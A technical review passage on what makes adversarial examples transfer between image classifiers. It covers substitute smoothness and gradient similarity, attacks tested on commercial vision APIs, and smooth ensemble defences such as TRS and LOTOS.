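Adversarial training affects both smoothness and similarity, so Zhang and colleagues also tried penalties on the input gradient and on the Jacobian, which should lower curvature without changing the training images. They compared these with SAM, which Gubri and colleagues had also found to improve transfer, and limited the strength of each method so that the substitutes kept more than 90% accuracy.

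The table gives CIFAR-10 transfer rates, in per cent, for PGD at 4/255. The similarity column gives the average cosine similarity with an ordinary VGG-16, and the figure for adversarial training is for a budget of 0.01.

| Training of the ResNet-18 substitute | Similarity with VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 54.3 | 42.3 | 53.6 | 70.7 |
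| Adversarial, small budget | 0.139 | 59.0 | 50.3 | 53.3 | 65.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 62.3 | 55.6 | 56.5 | 63.7 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 74.2 | 65.8 | 72.6 | 84.1 |
| SAM | 0.196 | 76.1 | 64.3 | 74.5 | 88.5 |
| SAM with Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 83.1 | 70.1 | 79.4 | 91.5 |

The VGG-16 results come close to a controlled comparison. The input-gradient penalty left gradient similarity almost unchanged but raised transfer by 13 points, which suggests that lower curvature helps even when the gradients are no more similar. The Jacobian penalty, which also lowers curvature, raised similarity to 0.185 and transfer by a further 10 points. Small changes in similarity seem to have a large effect on transfer. Between ordinary training and SAM with the Jacobian penalty, average similarity rises only from 0.141 to 0.219, a change in angle from about 82 to 77 degrees, yet the transfer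 rate rises from 42.3% to 70.1%.

At 4/255, the input-gradient penalty lowered transfer to DenseNet-121 by 7 points but raised transfer to the other three targets. At larger attack budgets it also raised transfer to DenseNet-121, from 93.0% to 96.9% at 8/255 and from 98.6% to 99.9% at 16/255. This fits the idea that low curvature matters more over longer distances. Mild adversarial training also lowered transfer to DenseNet-121 at 4/255, and it made almost no difference for Inception v3. With AutoAttack instead of PGD, however, it raised the DenseNet-121 rate from 58.6% to 61.0%, a difference well within the spread across seeds.

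Mildly robust substitutes are therefore the best among adversarially trained ones, but not the best overall. SAM and the Jacobian penalty each improved transfer to every target by much more than mild adversarial training did. Zhang and colleagues also combined SAM with the input-gradient penalty, but at 4/255 the combination was only 2 or 3 points better than the penalty alone.

SAM beat the input-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 combinations of target and attack budget on CIFAR-10, but the penalty won in 11 of 12 on ImageNette. The differences were large for targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target assigns the label the attacker chose. At a budget of 8/255, the average targeted success rate on ImageNette was 10.0% for ordinary training, 24.7% for SAM, 45.8% for the Jacobian penalty, and 52.1% for SAM and the Jacobian penalty combined. The less smooth substitute was better on one dataset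 and worse on the other, so smoothness alone cannot predict which substitute transfers best.

It is unclear why SAM should raise gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues compared ResNets trained in different ways and found that SAM aligned better with every other method than ordinary training did. They suggest that a network trained with SAM resembles an average over many possible networks, but call this explanation speculative. They also infer from the triangle inequality for angles that similarity between networks of one architecture should carry over to other architectures. The measurements on VGG-16 are much better evidence for this, because the inequality guarantees very little at angles near 80 degrees. If a substitute's gradient is 60 degrees from another network's, and that network's gradient is 82 degrees from the target's, the angle between substitute and target can be anything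 from 22 to 142 degrees.

Changing the substitute improved transfer more than changing the attack did. Plain PGD from the substitute trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty had an average success rate of about 80% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, compared with about 60% for a momentum attack from an ordinary substitute. Applying momentum to a SAM substitute added another 5 points.

These gains are harder to compare with those of LRS, which was tested with different substitutes and targets. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* finds that research on transfer attacks lacks a standard evaluation framework, which can bias such comparisons.

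Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of vision transformers, testing transfer only to convolutional networks. At 16/255, transfer from ViT-B/16 to six targets averaged 39% for the standard version and 61% for one trained with SAM. But only the standard version was pretrained on a larger dataset and trained with strong data augmentation, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from SAM.

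### Data augmentation and label smoothing

Data augmentation alters the training examples, usually to improve accuracy on new images. Zhang and colleagues tested four methods. Cutout hides a random region of an image. Mixup averages two images and their labels, while CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly. Label smoothing changes only the labels, moving some of the probability from the correct label to the others.

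The table gives CIFAR-10 results for PGD at 4/255 with DenseNet-121 as the target. Clean accuracy refers to the strongest setting.

| Method | Similarity with VGG-16 | Clean accuracy (%) | Transfer, weakest setting (%) | Transfer, strongest setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.141 | 94.40 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 95.79 | 67.7 | 49.5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 94.35 | 43.4 | 40.8 |
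| Mixup | 0.035 | 96.13 | 47.1 | 22.8 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 95.93 | 39.8 | 15.1 |

Label smoothing provides the clearest evidence that low curvature is not enough for good transfer. It made the loss smoother on both datasets, and more so at stronger settings, but transfer fell well below that of an ordinary substitute. A plausible reason is that gradient similarity dropped from 0.141 to 0.047. Mixup, CutMix and cutout mostly increased curvature on CIFAR-10, so their poor transfer could come from either higher curvature or lower gradient similarity.

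The results also complicate Wang and Farnia's claim that substitutes that generalise better produce better attacks. Strong mixup and CutMix gave the smallest gaps between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the lowest transfer rates. The gap was wider for the input-gradient penalty (7.2 points) than for ordinary training (5.6), although the penalty improved transfer to most targets. However, these gaps are for unaltered images, while Wang and Farnia measured accuracy on attacked ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that spectral normalisation improves transfer by making the substitute smoother. They did not train a normalised substitute to check this, but it would fit the AlexNet results in which transfer rose without better generalisation.

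### The off-manifold explanation

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation for why adversarial training with a large budget reduces gradient similarity. They make the common assumption that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. An adversarial perturbation can push an image off this manifold, and a larger budget gives it more scope to do so. A substitute trained on many off-manifold images fits natural images less well, so its gradients differ from those of a target trained only on natural images.

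The augmentation experiments support the broader idea that any change to the training distribution can reduce similarity. All four methods reduced it on CIFAR-10, and stronger settings generally reduced it more. On ImageNette, cutout had little effect, possibly because those substitutes started from networks already trained on ImageNet.

But none of this shows that leaving the manifold is the cause. Label smoothing changes no images, yet it removed two thirds of the similarity. A more direct test would compare adversarial training on perturbations that stay on the manifold with training on perturbations of the same size that leave it. A generative model could supply the on-manifold perturbations.

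If a mismatch in training data were the whole explanation, a substitute and target trained in the same way should agree closely. Zhang and colleagues' measurements on VGG-16 targets allow this to be checked:

| Training of the target | Similarity of an ordinary substitute | Similarity of a substitute trained like the target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.131 | 0.178 |
| Cutout | 0.135 | 0.140 |
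| Mixup | 0.038 | 0.160 |
| CutMix | 0.056 | 0.064 |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 0.022 |

Matching the training helped a great deal for mixup and somewhat for adversarial training. It made almost no difference for CutMix or label smoothing, so these methods must reduce similarity in some other way too.

Greater similarity also doesn't always bring more transfer. Against a mixup-trained VGG-16, the mixup substitute had about four times the similarity of the ordinary one, but its attacks succeeded less often (54.4% compared with 69.3%). Higher curvature in the mixup substitute might explain this, consistent with the trade-off. However, an account with two factors can explain most results after the fact unless their relative weights are known in advance.

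### How well the two factors predict transfer

Zhang and colleagues estimated those weights with a separate linear regression across their substitutes for each target and attack budget. Smoothness and similarity together accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in transfer rates (R²) on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Adding the substitute's accuracy and the attack's success rate on the substitute raised R² by at most 5 percentage points.

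The correlations for DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 show how the relative importance of smoothness and gradient similarity changes with the attack budget. A positive correlation for smoothness means that smoother substitutes transferred better.

| Attack budget | Correlation of smoothness with transfer | Correlation of similarity with transfer | R² for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
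| 8/255 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 16/255 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

At the smallest budget, similarity alone accounts for about 77% of the variation (the square of its correlation). At the largest, smoothness alone accounts for 49% and similarity alone for 34%, and together they account for 77%. This shift from similarity towards smoothness appears for every CIFAR-10 target and agrees with the earlier argument that curvature matters more over longer distances. On ImageNette, the shift was weaker, and similarity had the higher correlation at every budget.

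These figures show that the two quantities describe the tested substitutes well, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Many of the substitutes are versions of the same few training methods at different strengths, so they are not independent examples. The published R² values measure how well the regression fits these substitutes, and it may predict less well for a new training method. Accuracy appears unimportant partly because Zhang and colleagues kept it within a narrow range.

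Gradient similarity should correlate strongly with transfer, because for a very small perturbation it nearly determines how much the attack raises the target's loss. Knowing that a substitute's gradients are similar to the target's therefore explains less than knowing why training made them similar. An attacker also cannot compute similarity with a hidden target and has to rely on training methods that raised it for other models.

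### Tests on commercial services

In 2022, Mao and colleagues concluded from a large study of commercial image classifiers that adversarial training and data augmentation had no strong relationship with transfer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by submitting their ImageNette examples to services run by Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent, first at 8/255 and then at 16/255.

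| Training of the ResNet-50 substitute | Amazon | Baidu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.4 / 13.4 | 30.0 / 53.8 | 18.6 / 52.2 |
| CutMix | 8.0 / 10.8 | 19.4 / 35.0 | 12.4 / 29.2 |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 1 | 9.6 / 24.0 | 38.2 / 60.4 | 35.0 / 82.6 |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 5 | 7.8 / 16.0 | 22.2 / 53.4 | 15.6 / 60.0 |
| SAM | 10.2 / 16.4 | 37.2 / 59.2 | 36.2 / 68.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 10.4 / 23.6 | 45.8 / 60.0 | 48.8 / 86.0 |
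| SAM with input-gradient penalty | 11.0 / 28.4 | 54.2 / 63.8 | 55.8 / 93.4 |

On all three services, the smaller training budget gave better attacks than the larger one, and CutMix gave worse attacks than ordinary training. This supports Zhang and colleagues' results in a setting where the attacker does not know the target's architecture or training data. It may also help explain the disagreement with Mao and colleagues. Small and large training budgets can affect transfer in opposite directions, so a comparison that combines them might find no overall relationship.

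At an attack budget of 8/255, the larger training budget did worse than ordinary training on every service. At 16/255, it did better on Amazon and Alibaba and about the same on Baidu. Whether strong adversarial training harms a substitute therefore depends on the attack budget.

The Amazon results at 8/255 are weak evidence, because all the rates in the table lie between 7.8% and 11.0%. The targeted rates on Amazon are also hard to interpret. The ordinary substitute's targeted success rate at 8/255 was 23.0%, more than twice its untargeted rate. A targeted success should be harder to achieve if it requires the service to replace the correct label with the chosen one, so the two rates probably use different criteria. The differences on Baidu and Alibaba are much larger, but the published rates are single figures with no measure of spread.

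## Ensembles of smooth models: when smoothness lowers transfer and when it raises it

A defender can run several models on the same input and combine their predictions by averaging the probabilities or taking a vote. This helps only if attacks transfer poorly between members, so that a perturbation that fools one usually fails on the others. Suppose a perturbation has a 20% chance of fooling each member. If the failures are independent, it fools a majority of three members about 10% of the time, and a majority of nine about 2% of the time. If every perturbation that fools one member fools all of them, the ensemble fails 20% of the time however many members it has.

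Two studies seem to disagree about whether smoothness helps. *TRS*, whose lower bound on transfer Zhang and colleagues adapted, concludes that an ensemble's members should be smooth. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) found that lowering the Lipschitz constant of every layer increased transfer between members.

### An upper bound on transfer

In *TRS*, a model is β-smooth if the change in its loss gradient between any two inputs is at most β times the distance between them. β is therefore a limit on curvature over the whole input space. Let F and G be two β-smooth models, and take an attack on F with an L2 budget of ε. The share of images that both models classify correctly before the attack and misclassify after it is at most

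(ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²),

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on unaltered images, and B is the greatest length that either model's loss gradient can have. S is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients on any input, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to a wrong label.

The square root appears because one perturbation cannot point fully along two different gradients. The best compromise points halfway between them, so its component along each gradient is its length times the cosine of half the angle between them. That cosine equals √((1 + S)/2), which is 1 for identical gradients and 0.71 for perpendicular ones. The term βε² accounts for the gradients changing direction over the length of the perturbation.

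The next table gives the bound for two models with average losses of 0.1, an ℓ_min of 2 and an attack budget of 0.5.

| B | β | Identical gradients (S = 1) | Perpendicular gradients (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 22% |
| 1 | 4 | No bound | Above 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% | 15% |

Steepness and curvature affect this bound more than gradient similarity does. Even with no curvature, changing the gradients from identical to perpendicular extends the range of budgets that the bound covers by only 17%. The bound can also be low for two identical models if B and β are so small that the attack rarely fools either. Smooth models with dissimilar gradients can therefore have a low bound, but according to the formula this is mostly because each model is robust on its own.

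The bound is probably vacuous for real networks, because ℓ_min is a minimum over all images. If a network gives a wrong label a probability of 99% on even one image, ℓ_min is at most 0.01, and the denominator is negative at any useful perturbation budget. As with the lower bound, the theorem is useful as a hint about what to control, but not for predicting a transfer rate.

*TRS* also explains why dissimilar gradients alone are not enough to lower transfer. Two decision boundaries could be shaped like the small teeth of a saw, with one shifted by half a tooth. Wherever one slopes up, the other slopes down, so the gradients can be perpendicular almost everywhere. But the boundaries are never further apart than the height of a tooth, so a perturbation that clearly crosses one will usually cross the other. Boundaries with low curvature cannot have such small teeth.

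### Two loss terms

The training method, also called TRS (Transferability Reduced Smooth), adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy loss for every pair of members:

λ_a · |cos(∇ℓ_F(x), ∇ℓ_G(x))| + λ_b · max (‖∇ℓ_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇ℓ_G(x̂)‖).

The maximum is over points x̂ within a chosen L-infinity distance of the training image x, and λ_a and λ_b set the strength of the terms.

The first term pushes the two gradients towards a right angle. Without the absolute value, the loss would be lowest when the gradients pointed in opposite directions, and *TRS* argues that such models would contradict each other rather than merely differ.

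The second term penalises the lengths of the gradients at the steepest point that a PGD search finds near the image. It therefore controls steepness, whereas β in the theorem measures curvature. *TRS* justifies the substitution with an earlier result that bounds curvature through gradient size for common networks. However, one can be small while the other is large, as the earlier one-variable example showed. Still, if no gradient in a region is longer than g, no two gradients there can differ by more than 2g, so the penalty limits how much the gradient can change in total, though not how abruptly.

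Penalising steepness around every training image also makes each ensemble member harder to attack on its own. Experiments with the smoothness term must therefore separate this benefit from any reduction in transfer between members.

### White-box and transfer attacks on TRS ensembles

*TRS* compares the method with several other ways of training an ensemble. ADP makes the members spread their remaining probability differently over the incorrect classes. GAL penalises similarity between the members' gradients. DVERGE, the strongest of the alternatives, uses a form of adversarial training to make the members rely on different fragile features.

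The table gives the accuracy of whole ensembles on CIFAR-10, in per cent, against white-box attacks with L-infinity budgets. PGD took 50 steps.

| Ensemble | FGSM, 0.02 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GAL | 19.2 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| DVERGE | 63.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| TRS without the smoothness term | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TRS with gradients penalised only at the image | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
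| Full TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

Full TRS was the most robust to PGD. Its lead over DVERGE was larger on MNIST, where TRS scored 85.1% and DVERGE 28.8% with a budget of 0.15. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, DVERGE did better by about 20 points with a budget of 0.02 and 28 points with 0.04. *TRS* describes this gap as slight and attributes it to DVERGE protecting mainly the direction of the gradient, the only direction FGSM uses.

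Without the smoothness term, the ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy against single-step FGSM and 0% against PGD. This would be expected if the models' gradients were dissimilar at the image but changed quickly nearby, because PGD could then adjust its direction at each step and find a perturbation that fooled the whole ensemble. Penalising the gradients only at the image recovered part of the robustness, and searching for the steepest nearby point to penalise recovered the rest.

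The result shows that the similarity term depends on the smoothness term, but not that smoothness lowered transfer, because the smoothness term also protects each member and a white-box attack on the whole ensemble measures both effects together. More direct evidence comes from attacks made on one member and tried on another. Among the methods compared, only DVERGE and TRS kept the success rates of these attacks low. GAL did not, although it also penalises gradient similarity. According to *TRS*, both of its terms are critical to the final robustness, and the smoothness term contributes slightly more.

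The transfer attacks used three ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight members as substitutes. Combining these with two loss functions and three random starts gave 18 attempts per image, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.06, or about 15/255, the TRS ensemble kept more than 25% accuracy, while every other ensemble compared kept less than 6%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, TRS kept more than 85%, and the next best, DVERGE, kept 20.2%. At very small budgets, DVERGE did about as well as TRS.

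These differences are large, but none of the three substitute ensembles had a smoothness penalty. Earlier experiments by Wang and Farnia and by Wu and colleagues suggest that a smoother substitute would have produced stronger attacks. *TRS* also tests three attacks designed to transfer better and reports similar results.

The ensemble's white-box robustness is modest in absolute terms. Its accuracy was 15.1% at a budget of 0.02, while a single adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 43.7% at the larger budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) in the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The two figures come from different networks and slightly different attacks.

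### Lowering the Lipschitz constant of every layer

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues controlled a different quantity, the spectral norm of each layer. Their method, FastClip, keeps this norm close to a chosen value C by reducing only the largest singular values, whereas spectral normalisation rescales the whole matrix. Rescaling the earlier example matrix to a norm of 1.6 shrank its smaller singular value from 2.24 to 0.53, but clipping would set both singular values to 1.6. Clipping therefore preserves more of a layer's sensitivity in the weaker directions.

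They trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of C. For each ordered pair of networks, they made adversarial examples on one with 50-step PGD and tested them on the other, then averaged the transfer rates over three ensembles trained from different random seeds. As C fell, each network became more robust, but the average transfer rate between networks rose. The paper states this trend in words but gives the rates only in a graph, and it does not state the attack's budget.

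The main version of this experiment leaves out batch normalisation, which can undo the constraint. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, tested this on a single ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With batch normalisation, clipping every layer's spectral norm to 1 raised accuracy under 50-step PGD only from 22.2% to 24.5%. Without it, the clipped network reached 41.4%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 92.1%, compared with 94.8% for the original. In a small test network, the spectral norm of the batch normalisation layer rose as the limit on the preceding convolution tightened. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues repeated the transfer experiment with batch normalisation and an approximate form of clipping, and transfer again rose as C fell.

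The thesis also presents the transfer experiment, but takes it from the *LOTOS* paper, so the two documents provide only one piece of evidence for the effect.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues support their result with an inequality. If the loss of each model has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and x′ is an adversarial example within distance ε of x, then the models' average losses R satisfy

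|R_F(x′) − R_G(x′)| ≤ |R_F(x) − R_G(x)| + 2Lε.

A smaller L brings the two losses closer together, but the inequality is compatible with any amount of transfer, because it follows only from the fact that neither loss can change by more than Lε. If the attack raises F's loss by the maximum, Lε, G's loss may rise by the same amount, stay the same, or fall by Lε, and the inequality holds in all three cases.

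The paper's second argument is more plausible. Clipping reduces the range of functions that the networks can learn, so two networks trained separately are more likely to end up alike. This could make their gradients more similar, but the paper does not report gradient similarity.

The definition of the transfer rate may explain part of the rise. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues count only examples that fool the first network, and ask what share of them also fool the second. The theorems in *TRS* instead concern the share of all images on which the attack fools both. Hypothetical figures show how the two rates can move in opposite directions:

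| Pair of models | Attack fools the first | Share of these that also fool the second | Attack fools both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Smoother | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Transfer rises from 50% to 70% by the definition in *LOTOS* but falls from 45% to 35% by the definition in *TRS*. *LOTOS* defines the rate so that it does not depend on how often the attack succeeds on the first model, but it may still depend on this indirectly. A smoother network resists the attack on many images, and the images on which the attack still succeeds probably lie close to a decision boundary. If the same images are difficult for both networks, the examples will transfer more often even if the networks have not become more alike. The share of images on which the attack fools both networks is more relevant to a defender.

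### Making corresponding layers orthogonal

LOTOS (Layer-wise Orthogonalization for Training Robust Ensembles) clips every layer and also trains the ensemble's members to be sensitive in different directions. It compares the same layer in two networks, whereas earlier certified networks used orthogonal weights within one network to preserve lengths.

Let A and B be the weight matrices of a layer in two members. Let v be the input direction that A stretches most and v′ the one that B stretches most. The penalty for this layer is

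max(0, ‖Av′‖ − m) + max(0, ‖Bv‖ − m),

where m is the greatest length that the penalty leaves alone, 0.8 by default. If A and B are both diag(1, 0.2), they share the same leading direction, so each length is 1 and the penalty is 0.4. If B is diag(0.2, 1) instead, each matrix shrinks the other's leading direction to 0.2, and there is no penalty. The training loss averages these penalties over all layers and pairs of networks.

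Each layer of a network has many sensitive directions, so separating only the leading ones may not be enough. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues give a theorem for convolutions with one input channel and one output channel on images that wrap around at the edges. It states that if A nearly cancels B's leading direction, A must also shrink B's next few. The proof assumes that the directions follow a matching order in both layers, which need not be true. For example, suppose that on a ring of 1,024 pixels, B averages each pixel's two neighbours and A takes half the difference between adjacent pixels. B preserves the length of both a constant row and a row that alternates between 1 and −1. A reduces the constant row to zero but leaves the alternating row at full length, whereas the theorem implies that A would shrink it to less than a fifth.

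The experiments give better support for using a single direction. Penalising the leading 15 directions instead of one lowered transfer by less than one further percentage point, and penalising 20 made training worse. Replacing the leading directions with random ones left transfer almost as high as with clipping alone, so the choice of direction matters.

Applying the penalty to only the first layer worked about as well as applying it to every convolution. The method can therefore be used when the members have different architectures, because their first layers all receive the same image. Orthogonalising the first layers lowered transfer between members in ensembles of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a DLA network (a deeper convolutional design).

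Orthogonalisation made the individual networks slightly less robust than clipping alone did, and the loss was larger for smaller m. To test whether the lower transfer made up for this loss, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attacked whole ensembles with adversarial examples from separately trained substitutes, some ordinary and some clipped. The table gives robust accuracy under 50-step PGD, as a percentage of the images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack. All networks had batch normalisation.

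| Three members | Ordinary | Clipped to 1 | Clipped and orthogonalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | 26.7 | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 18.9 | 20.2 |
| DLA, CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.0 |

The paper highlights a gain of 6 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, of which clipping alone provided 4.9. Orthogonalisation added the other 1.1, which is close to the spread between runs, although it added a similar amount in all four rows. Ensembles of clipped networks were also more robust than ensembles of ordinary networks in every row, so any harm from greater transfer between members was smaller than the benefit of more robust members.

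Without batch normalisation, which makes clipping more accurate, orthogonalisation had a much larger effect. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues varied the number of ResNet-18 members on CIFAR-10:

| Training | One network | Three | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| Clipped to 1 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| Clipped and orthogonalised | – | 32.2 | 45.1 |

Combining nine ordinary networks raised accuracy by less than one point over a single network, and combining nine clipped networks raised it by 1.3 points. In both cases, perturbations that fooled one member evidently fooled most of the others. The clipped networks gained about as much from being combined as the ordinary ones did, whereas they should have gained less if the extra transfer between them had harmed the ensemble's accuracy. With orthogonalised layers, going from three members to nine added 12.9 points.

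The protection that clipping gives an ensemble depends on the attacker's substitute model. In a further test without batch normalisation, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used one ordinary substitute and four with layers clipped to values between 0.8 and 1.5.

| Ensemble under attack | Ordinary substitute | Clipped substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.3 | 13.1 to 15.7 |
| Clipped to 1 | 39.0 | 12.9 to 19.8 |
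| Clipped and orthogonalised | 43.8 | 18.5 to 27.1 |

The clipped ensemble was about 20 points more robust than the ordinary one against attacks crafted on the ordinary substitute, but it lost most or all of this lead against attacks crafted on clipped substitutes. An evaluation that uses only ordinary substitutes, like the main transfer test in *TRS*, may therefore overstate how well a smooth ensemble resists an informed attacker.

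Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also trained ensembles with TRS. On CIFAR-10 with three ResNet-18 members, TRS alone reached 30.8% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 30.3% for an ordinary ensemble. Adding clipping raised this to 35.9%, and adding orthogonalisation as well raised it to 41.5%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. The small gain from TRS alone conflicts with the large advantage reported in the TRS paper. Possible reasons are that this test included clipped substitutes and that it used default settings for both methods.

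Orthogonalisation adds little training time once the networks are clipped. One epoch for three ResNet-18 networks took 33 seconds with ordinary training, 75 with clipping, 79 with LOTOS and 158 with TRS. Adversarial training took 313 seconds but gave much more protection, with a robust accuracy of 60.1%. Adding LOTOS to it gave 61.7%, a difference small enough to be chance variation between runs. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report no white-box attack on the ensembles apart from measuring transfer between members, so these figures do not cover an attacker who has all the members' weights.

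### Two linear classifiers

Two linear classifiers show how attacks can transfer well or poorly between smooth models. Each has two classes and a margin of w · x, where w is a weight vector of length 1. The margin is linear in x, so it has zero curvature and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Suppose both classify an image correctly with a margin of 0.1. The shortest perturbation that reaches the first classifier's boundary then has length 0.1.

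An attacker takes a slightly longer step, of 0.12, directly against the first weight vector. The first margin falls to −0.02, and the label flips. If θ is the angle between the two weight vectors, the second margin becomes

0.1 − 0.12 · cos θ.

| Angle | Second margin after the step | Second classifier fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.020 | Yes |
| 30° | −0.004 | Yes |
| 45° | 0.015 | No |
| 90° | 0.100 | No |

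The second label flips only if cos θ is greater than 0.1/0.12, that is, when θ is below about 34 degrees. The two classifiers are equally smooth in every row, so whether the attack transfers depends only on the angle.

When an ensemble's members have low curvature, their gradients change little over an attack step, so the angle between those gradients at the original image stays relevant throughout the step. This helps the defender if the angle is wide and the attacker if it is narrow. TRS training encourages both smoothness and a wide angle. The clipping experiment imposed smoothness without controlling the angle, and transfer rose. Transfer fell when LOTOS also pushed the members' sensitive directions apart. The two studies are therefore compatible, since neither found that smoothness lowers transfer without something else to keep the members different.

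A wide angle gives less protection against an attacker who knows both classifiers. The attacker can fool both by stepping in the direction halfway between the two, which takes a length just above 0.1/cos(θ/2). A step of 0.12 is enough at any angle up to about 67 degrees, and about 0.141 is enough even when the weight vectors are perpendicular. Fooling N mutually perpendicular classifiers at once takes a length of 0.1 · √N, or 0.17 for three and 0.3 for nine. This may partly explain why LOTOS gained so much from additional members, although the attacker there worked from an outside substitute.

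The example does not explain why clipping raised the transfer rate, because it sets the angle by hand. In the experiment, any change in the angle would have to come from training. Measuring the gradient similarity between members at each value of C would show whether clipped networks become more alike or whether the attack succeeds on a more vulnerable selection of images.

It also assumes that smooth and unsmooth models differ only in curvature, while both studies mainly controlled steepness. Rescaling a linear classifier changes its steepness but not whether an attack fools it. In a deep network, limiting steepness changes what the network learns, including its margins and the features it uses.

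The threshold of 34 degrees applies to a step only 20% longer than necessary. The gradients of separately trained networks usually differ by much larger angles. Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, which corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. At that angle, the step would have to be about 0.71 long to flip the second label. Attacks on real networks can transfer at such angles because the usual budgets are many times the distance to the nearest boundary. For the CIFAR-10 image that Brau and colleagues tested on an ordinary ResNet-56, an L-infinity attack at 8/255 could be about 25 times as long as that distance.

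## Tests on larger sets of models and on the smoothness of the target

Most of the transfer experiments above compare a few networks that the researchers trained themselves, and vary only the substitute. Two studies from November 2025 tested the link more widely. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) ran nine attacks across 181 published models. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* kept the attacker's substitutes fixed and varied the smoothness of the target.

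### Ten substitutes from 68 defended models

Fenaux and colleagues took their defended models from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. They sorted 68 CIFAR-10 models by white-box accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, divided the ranking into tenths, and picked one model at random from each. They used each of these ten models as a substitute to attack all the other defended CIFAR-10 models. For each of the nine attacks, they computed the correlation between the substitute's robust accuracy and the attack's success against the targets. All the correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and the researchers concluded that the substitute's robustness matters little.

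This experiment did not measure the Lipschitz constant or the curvature of any model. Robust accuracy is only an indirect sign of either, because Yang and colleagues found that networks with similar local Lipschitz constants can differ widely in robust accuracy. The published models also differ in architecture, training data and type of defence, and any of these differences could hide an effect of smoothness.

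Ten substitutes are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. With ten, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it only about three times in ten, and around 29 substitutes would be needed to detect it four times in five. Attacking dozens of targets makes each substitute's average more precise, but it doesn't add substitutes. The nine attacks aren't independent tests, because they all use the same ten networks.

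A correlation also measures only how well a straight line fits. Suppose ten substitutes, evenly spaced in robustness, had transfer rates of 12, 16, 19, 21, 22, 22, 21, 19, 16 and 12%. The correlation would be zero, even though robustness fully determined transfer. A correlation near zero could therefore hide the rise and fall that Zhang and colleagues found. The ten RobustBench substitutes may also all lie beyond the peak, because they were probably trained for much larger budgets than the models that helped transfer most. Zhang and colleagues also attacked ordinary targets, whereas the attacks from these ten substitutes were tested only on defended ones.

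The main experiment of Fenaux and colleagues is more informative about the role of the target. They compared ordinary substitutes with the least robust, the median and the most robust defended model. The table shows the increase in the targets' error rates, in percentage points, averaged over the nine attacks. The ImageNet budget was 4/255.

| Substitute | Ordinary targets, CIFAR-10 | Defended targets, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary targets, ImageNet | Defended targets, ImageNet |
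|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 2.5 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| Least robust defended | 14.7 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Median defended | 20.9 | 9.0 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Most robust defended | 22.2 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

Attacks worked best when the substitute and target were both ordinary or both defended. Whether they matched mattered far more than how robust the defended substitute was. For some attacks, success rose and then fell slightly as the substitute became more robust. VNI-FGSM is a momentum attack that also uses gradients from nearby points. Against defended CIFAR-10 targets, it added 3.4 points with ordinary substitutes and 10.3, 17.2 and 15.6 points with the three defended ones, in order of robustness. Three defended models are too few to establish a peak, but a single correlation could easily fail to show one.

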